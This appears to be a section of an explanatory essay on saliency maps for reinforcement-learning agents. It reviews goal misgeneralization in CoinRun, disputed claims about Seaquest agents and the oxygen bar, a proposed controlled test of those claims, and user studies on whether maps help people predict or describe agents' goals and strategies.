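
### A coin that moved

An experiment with the game CoinRun separated agents' ability to play from the goal they had learned. The player runs through a level from left to right, avoiding enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained agents on levels where the coin was always at the right-hand end, next to a wall. They then put the coin in random places. The agents still avoided obstacles competently, but they usually ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level.

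A saliency map made during training could have marked the coin, the wall or both, and a viewer would naturally have concluded that the agent was pursuing the coin. The agent's behaviour in those levels could not have contradicted this, because running right always led to the coin. Moving the coin made it possible to tell whether the agent had learned to pursue it or just to run right.

The actor and the critic had also learned different substitutes for the coin. The actor had learned to go right, and kept going past walls when it could. The critic gave the highest values to states where the agent was touching a wall. An accurate map of the critic might therefore highlight the wall, and someone who mistook it for a map of the policy would predict that the agent stops there.

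Training on more varied levels largely fixed the behaviour. Langosco and colleagues found a large improvement when only 2% of the training levels had randomly placed coins. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of the level could find them anywhere in the level. Whether an agent treats a visible coin as its goal or as irrelevant can therefore depend on which levels it trained on.

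### The diver and the torpedo

Zahavy and colleagues describe a saliency map from Seaquest with the words "A diver is noticed in the saliency map but misunderstood as an enemy". The agent was shooting at the diver. Atrey and colleagues use this as their example of an unfalsifiable claim, because it's unclear what observation could show that the agent had not "misunderstood" the diver. Firing can be read as mistaking the diver for an enemy, and not firing would still leave open that the agent misunderstood the diver in some other way, or only on this occasion.

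The claim becomes testable once it predicts what the agent does. In the template, the claim is that the diver is salient, that the agent has learned one representation for both divers and enemies, and that it therefore reacts to a diver as it would to an enemy in the same place. An experimenter could save a state with a diver in the line of fire and make two copies, replacing the diver with a shark in one and with empty water in the other. The table shows how strongly the agent should prefer firing over its other actions under each of three explanations.

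| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The agent takes the diver for an enemy | Similar for the diver and the shark, and lower for empty water |
| The agent fires out of habit | Similar in all three cases |
| The agent distinguishes divers from enemies, or ignores divers | Higher for the shark than for the diver or empty water |

This agent mainly shoots, so it may well have fired from habit. If so, it didn't aim the torpedo at the diver, and the diver's brightness on the map had nothing to do with the shot.

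How the agent steers could provide further evidence. An agent that takes divers for enemies should dodge them at close range, while one that ignores them should pass through them and pick some up by accident. Zahavy and colleagues' agent never collected more than two divers, which is compatible with either explanation. One of their maps marks both a diver and an enemy, and another leaves a diver unmarked, so the test would need many states.

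### Screens made to suit each action

The survey's third claim with experimental support came from *Finding and Visualizing Weaknesses of Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Rupprecht, Ibrahim and Pal, 2019). Atrey and colleagues list its method under perturbation maps, but it is closer to the reverse of a saliency map. The method starts with an output and searches for a screen that makes that output large, whereas a saliency map starts with a screen and shows which parts matter.

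Searching directly over pixels produced meaningless pictures, so Rupprecht and colleagues trained a second network on 10,000 frames of the agent's play to compress each screen into 100 numbers and rebuild the screen from them. They could then adjust these numbers until the agent assigned a high value to a chosen action on the rebuilt screen. During training, they used guided backpropagation only to make the second network reproduce small details such as the ball in Pong.

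Many of the Seaquest screens the researchers generated had a low or very low oxygen bar, whichever action they chose. Going up is the only sensible action when the oxygen is that low, so they concluded that the agent had not learned the importance of surfacing. They then watched it play several games and found that it died mainly from suffocation, not from collisions.

The games are good evidence of the failure, although the paper doesn't count them or the deaths. The generated screens are weaker evidence, because Q(s,a) may be high only because the state's value is high, even if a isn't the best action. Of the two hypothetical agents, only Y ever surfaces, but both assign surfacing its highest value when the tank is full, so a search for high Q(surface) would return a full tank for each. Maximizing Q(surface) − Q(fire) would distinguish the agents, because the search would return an empty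 tank for Y but no particular oxygen level for X.

The screens might also show low oxygen because the training frames did. An agent that often suffocates spends a lot of time with little oxygen, so a network trained on its games will tend to produce such screens for any target. Comparing the oxygen levels with those in randomly generated screens would test this explanation. The agent had trained for only two million steps, so the result is weak evidence about better-trained agents.

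Rupprecht and colleagues used the same method to make a successful prediction about an agent driving a simulated car. During the agent's training, pedestrians crossed the road carefully. The researchers generated screens in which the agent expected a low reward. These screens contained other cars and red lights, but none showed the car about to hit a person, so the researchers suspected that the agent had not learned to avoid pedestrians. When they put it in a world where people crossed while looking at their phones, it ran them over. As in CoinRun, the original environment would not have exposed the problem, because careful pedestrians keep out of the way of any car.

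### A direct test of the oxygen bar

No study described so far has varied the oxygen level in Seaquest while keeping everything else the same. HackAtari comes close, with a version of the game in which the oxygen stays at 100%. According to Delfosse and colleagues, agents in the original game usually learn to shoot until the oxygen runs out, but agents trained with unlimited oxygen also learn to surface once they have enough divers. Their oxygen is never low, so this confirms that an agent can learn to surface for another reason.

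An experimenter who can hold the oxygen at 100% should also be able to hold it at 10% or 50%. A direct test could then have three steps.

1. **Save the states.** The experimenter collects several hundred states at different depths, with and without enemies nearby, and sorts them by the number of divers aboard. Some should come from human games, because a poor agent may never reach the situations that matter.
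2. **Change only the oxygen.** For each state, the experimenter makes copies with oxygen levels from nearly empty to full and records the agent's action probabilities in each.
3. **Follow the play.** The experimenter lets the agent continue from every copy, several times if its actions or the game are partly random, and records whether it surfaces before the oxygen runs out.

The second step could fail if the agent uses earlier frames as well as the current one. Agents like the first DQN take in four frames at once, so the bar has to be consistent across all four. The easiest way to ensure this is to change the oxygen a few frames earlier and replay the same moves. An agent with a memory also needs enough frames to replace what it remembers of the old level. Atrey and colleagues warn that their method would not work well for testing such agents with repeated changes.

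The number of divers has to stay fixed within each comparison, because an agent that is low on oxygen should surface only if it has a diver aboard. Averaging over states with and without divers could hide the agent's sensible response in each case.

Six of the eighteen actions move the submarine up, so the quantity to compare is their total probability. For a state s with the oxygen set to o, this is

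P_up(s,o) = Σ_a π(a | s,o), summed over the six upward actions.

The effect of low oxygen in state s is P_up(s, low) − P_up(s, full), where P_up is the probability that the agent chooses an upward action. For a DQN, which outputs values instead of probabilities, the experimenter can count how often the highest-valued action is upward. Recording V(s) would show whether the oxygen level affects the state value without affecting the choice.

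Following the play is necessary because a change in the probabilities may still be too small to save the submarine. Suppose it needs 40 more upward moves than downward ones to reach the surface, and has enough oxygen for 100 actions. With a full tank, it moves up 30% of the time and down 30%, so on average it stays at the same depth. If low oxygen makes one agent move up 50% of the time and down 30%, the submarine rises by only about 20 moves and usually runs out of oxygen. If low oxygen makes a second agent move up 80% of the time and down 10%, the submarine rises by about 70 and easily reaches the surface. The oxygen level affects both agents' actions, but only the second has learned to surface in time.

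| Low oxygen makes upward moves more likely | The submarine surfaces in time | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| No | No | The agent has not learned to surface for air, however bright the bar is on a map |
| No | Yes | It surfaces for another reason, such as having a diver aboard |
| Yes | No | It responds to the oxygen, but too weakly or too late |
| Yes | Yes | It has learned to surface for air, provided that it stays down longer when the tank is full |

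Researchers could also use the same states to test the saliency maps. They would make a map of P_up for each saved state and check whether the oxygen bar is brightest in the states where changing the oxygen has the largest effect. A method that passed would give them a quick way to find the states worth testing in other agents. If the bar were equally bright in states where the oxygen made no difference to the action, its brightness would not be evidence that the agent goes up for air.

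## What people can infer from the maps

A saliency map is useful only if people draw the right conclusions from it, and few researchers have checked whether they do. *A Comparative User Evaluation of XRL Explanations using Goal Identification* (Towers, Du and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey by Milani and colleagues that found user studies in only 16 of 74 papers on explaining agents. The 2025 paper adds that few papers ask users questions with a right answer, although the number is growing. In studies that ask such questions, how well the maps work depends largely on whether people have to say where the agent looks, which action comes next, or what strategy it follows.

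### Hint pixels in Breakout

The best result for saliency maps comes from Greydanus and colleagues, who trained agents to copy the moves of a strong "expert" agent and added a row of "hint pixels" to the top of every frame. For the "overfit" agents, the hints showed the expert's most probable action, so these agents could copy it without looking at the game. For the control agents, the hints were random. After three million frames, all the agents scored at least as well as people. The researchers couldn't tell the two kinds apart by watching them play, but their saliency maps differed clearly in all three games.

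The researchers then showed 31 students videos of an overfit agent and a control agent playing Breakout, first without saliency maps and then with them. Each time, they asked the students which agent had the more robust strategy.

| Answer | Without maps | With maps |
|---|---|---|
| Control agent | 35.5% | 58.1% |
| Overfit agent | 48.4% | 25.8% |
| Can't tell | 16.1% | 16.1% |

With the maps, the number of correct answers rose from 11 to 18, and 21 students said that the overfit agent mainly used the hint pixels. Without the maps, 21 had said that it used the ball.

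Saliency maps suit this test well because it was mainly about where the agent looks, and the researchers had put the hints in a known place, away from the ball, the paddle and the bricks. The hints contained only the expert's action, and the agents learned only to copy the expert, so an agent that responded to the hints was almost certainly using them to choose its moves. By contrast, an agent playing Seaquest may use the oxygen bar only to estimate the state value.

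No separate group watched the videos twice without maps, so a second viewing alone may have changed some answers. The students' comments suggest that the maps were the main reason people switched, since those who did generally mentioned that the overfit agent attended to "the green dots". Even after seeing the maps, 13 of the 31 students didn't pick the control agent.

### Solving chess puzzles

In a study by Puri and colleagues, saliency maps sometimes helped people solve chess puzzles and sometimes hindered them. Forty players rated between 1600 and 2000 tried to solve fifteen puzzles, each shown either without a map or with one of three kinds of map of Stockfish's move.

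| Map | Puzzles solved | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 56.67% | 77.53 s |
| SARFA | 72.41% | 67.02 s |
| Greydanus and colleagues | 40.84% | 70.95 s |
| Iyer and colleagues | 24.60% | 102.26 s |

The paper calls the maps of Iyer and colleagues "marginally better than showing no saliency maps", but by its own figures, players with these maps solved less than half as many puzzles as players without a map and took about 25 seconds longer. The last two rows may have been swapped, since the paper also says that the maps of Greydanus and colleagues often confused players. Even then, the claim would be wrong about accuracy, because players solved fewer puzzles with either kind of map than with none.

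Solving a puzzle is a different task from predicting what an agent will do. Each puzzle has one correct move, and a map of that move is a hint about the solution. SARFA marks the pieces that make the move work, so its map reveals more of the answer than a map that also marks irrelevant pieces. The players may have learned something about the position, but they did not have to predict Stockfish's move in a position without a map.

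The result also depends on Stockfish being very strong. A faithful map of a weak player's blunder would mark the pieces that led to the blunder. It would probably make people worse at solving the puzzle, though it could still help them understand the weak player.

### Predicting the next action

Iyer and colleagues asked 40 people to predict an agent's next move in Ms. Pac-Man. Everyone watched short clips that stopped when the agent had to choose a direction. Half of the participants then saw three screenshots from the end of the clip, and the other half saw object saliency maps of the same frames. Over ten clips, the group with maps was right 58.0% of the time and the group with screenshots 56.5%, which is not a significant difference.

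The maps were at a disadvantage because they didn't show the maze or make clear what each object was. But they probably had an advantage too, because object saliency depends on the action the agent is about to take, so the last map already contained some information about the answer.

The averages also hide differences between clips. In one clip, 75% of the people with screenshots expected the agent to turn left for a cherry, while 60% of those with maps correctly expected it to continue down towards some pellets. The screenshot group did better on another clip. Because the researchers compared the groups on ten clips, neither difference is convincing alone, but the overall pattern was statistically significant. Maps may therefore help when an agent's priorities differ from those of the person watching.

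In a separate task, the same participants judged whether a set of maps came from the clip they had just watched. They were right 61.0% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Matching a map to a clip is easier than predicting a move, so participants may simply have found these maps hard to read.

Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, ran a harder test with 124 people who had no AI training. They built a simple strategy game in which the agent had to attack one of four areas each turn. At 14 points in the game, participants predicted the attack and then saw what the agent did. One group saw saliency maps after each attack. Another saw reward bars, which split the agent's expected future score for each action into parts, such as damage to enemies and damage to friends. A third saw both, and a fourth saw neither.

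Participants saw the explanation only after making each prediction, so they could only apply what they had learned from earlier situations. This is closer to the ability needed to support a claim about learned behaviour. No kind of explanation consistently improved the predictions, and participants did not get better during the session.

In two situations, the agent attacked neither the strongest nor the weakest of several similar enemies, and every group did worse than guessing. This weakens the idea that maps help most when an agent is hard to anticipate. In three other situations, the group with both explanations did worst and the group with neither did best. Some people with no explanation used a simple rule, such as expecting the agent to attack the weakest enemy, while some with both tried to account for everything they had seen. The group with both explanations also ran out of time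 17 times, compared with 10 times for the other three groups combined.

### Describing the strategy

Anderson and colleagues got a better result when they asked the same participants to describe how the agent made its decisions. They scored the answers on four basic concepts, with small adjustments for further insights and errors. People who had seen both saliency maps and reward bars scored significantly higher than people who had seen neither (p = 0.005). Everyone who had seen reward bars also scored significantly higher, as a group, than everyone who hadn't (p = 0.012), but the same comparison for saliency maps gave only weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.086).

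Better descriptions did not consistently lead to better predictions. This may be partly because people can take the words for a good description from the explanation itself. Someone who has seen reward bars can write that the agent tries to maximize its total score, but still not know which enemy it will attack. The bars did reveal one subtle fault, which was that the agent overestimated the future penalty for harming its own side. All eight participants who noticed this had seen the bars. Of the 15 who noticed that the agent behaved differently when close to dying, 10 had seen saliency maps. About half of all participants had seen the maps, so this is at most a hint that they helped.

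In *Local and global explanations of agent behavior*, Huber, Weitz and colleagues (2021) tested whether saliency maps add anything to a well-chosen summary of an agent's play. They trained three Ms. Pac-Man agents. One played for the normal score, another earned rewards only for power pills, and the third received an extra penalty when a ghost caught it. The 133 participants watched a video of five short scenes for each agent. Some saw scenes from random points in the game. Others saw varied scenes, chosen by an algorithm, in which the agent's best action was worth much more than its second best. About half of each group also saw saliency maps overlaid in green.

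The participants then selected up to three objects that they thought mattered most to each agent's strategy. They gained points for correct choices and lost points for wrong ones. The table gives the average total over the three agents.

| | Random scenes | Selected scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Without maps | 1.50 | 2.50 |
| With maps | 0.73 | 2.55 |

The choice of scenes mattered much more than the maps. With random scenes, the maps may even have lowered the score. Huber and colleagues report a p-value of 0.965 for the hypothesis that the maps improved the score there. This appears to be a one-sided test. If so, testing for a lower score would have given a p-value of about 0.035.

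The maps seemed more useful when participants described the agents' strategies in their own words. Adding maps to selected scenes raised the average score from 1.50 to 2.13, although the evidence is weak (p = 0.088). Most of the gain came from participants noticing that the agents attended to the area around Pac-Man. Selected scenes helped participants identify the agents' goals, but maps did not. Participants could therefore learn from the maps where an agent looked without learning what it was trying to do.

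The participants also chose which of two agents should play for them. With random scenes, 54% of the choices were right without maps and 65% with them, which again is only weak evidence of a benefit (p = 0.062). With selected scenes, the maps made almost no difference.

In pilot studies, a few people misread the maps, thinking an agent was good because its attention was spread widely, when it had not yet learned what was important. Earlier studies had found small benefits from saliency maps of image classifiers. Huber and colleagues suggest that maps of agents are harder to read than those of classifiers because people also have to relate each highlight to a long series of decisions.

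### Identifying the goal

Towers and colleagues tested most directly whether people can infer an agent's strategy. They trained four Ms. Pac-Man agents with different goals: eating dots, eating energy pills and ghosts, surviving, and losing a life as quickly as possible. In each question, 100 participants saw a game screen with one of four kinds of explanation and chose which goal the agent was pursuing. Random guessing would be correct 25% of the time.

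| What the explanation showed | Correct answers | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|
| A video of the agent's play from a similar situation in training | 53.0% | 3.56 |
| The rewards the agent expected over the next 40 steps | 34.9% | 3.01 |
| The next action, described in words | 28.7% | 3.50 |
| A SARFA map | 22.5% | 3.23 |

People shown SARFA maps did no better than guessing at identifying an agent's goal, and their most common answer was wrong for every goal. They often mistook the agent whose goal was to die for one that was eating dots. When they said they were confident or very confident, they were right only 23.9% of the time.

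A likely reason is that a highlighted ghost, like a highlighted fish in Seaquest, can mean that the agent is hunting it, fleeing from it or, here, even running into it to lose a life. People have to guess the motive, which helps explain why Atrey and colleagues found explanations based on saliency maps highly subjective.

This was a hard test for SARFA, which explains single actions rather than goals. Some participants also found the survey or the explanations confusing. But the study suggests that ordinary viewers cannot reliably infer an agent's strategy from maps of single frames.

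People gave the video and the description of the next action almost the same ratings for understanding, although they were right nearly twice as often with the video. Studies that ask only whether people find a map useful can therefore mislead. *Why the Agent Made that Decision* (2024) showed 63 people nine decisions, with saliency maps from games including Seaquest, and over 89% found the maps helpful for understanding the agent. The participants found the maps plausible, but they might have been no better at predicting the agent than people who had not seen them.

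### Predicting behaviour in new situations

Some recent studies ask people to apply an explanation to a new situation, but the explanations are not saliency maps. In *Explaining Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2025), participants saw a case in which several agents failed at a task, with an explanation of which conditions the agents had not met, and then predicted the agents' behaviour in a second case. They answered significantly more questions correctly than with an existing method that explained each agent separately. *CausalXRL* (2026) describes a test in which people choose an agent's plan in a strategy game from a list of eight, such as building a barracks and then a particular kind of soldier. One group can look back at earlier states of the game, while the other sees a diagram of causes and effects.

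People also seem to look for information that saliency maps don't contain. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) analysed 363 explanations that participants wrote while learning to predict a robot's behaviour. Many discussed the costs of different features of the environment and the trade-offs between them. A saliency map can show that a feature matters, but not what the agent would give up to reach or avoid it. Reward bars show some of this directly, which may be why they improved people's descriptions more clearly than saliency maps did.

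*The Mirror Agent Model* (2026) proposes choosing the saliency maps that best communicate an agent's real policy to a viewer. It uses a model of an observer to estimate which policy a person would infer from the state, the action and the highlighted regions. This addresses the right problem, but it will only work if the model correctly predicts what people infer. The policy must also be known already, so the method could help to communicate what an agent has learned but not to discover it.

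The saved Seaquest states proposed for testing the oxygen bar could also be used to test what people learn from saliency maps. One group would watch clips of several agents with maps, and another would watch the same clips without them. Both groups would then predict whether each agent will surface before its air runs out, starting from new states with low or full oxygen. The clips should include an agent that never surfaces even though its maps mark the bar brightly. If the maps led people to expect that agent to surface, they would make its behaviour harder to predict.
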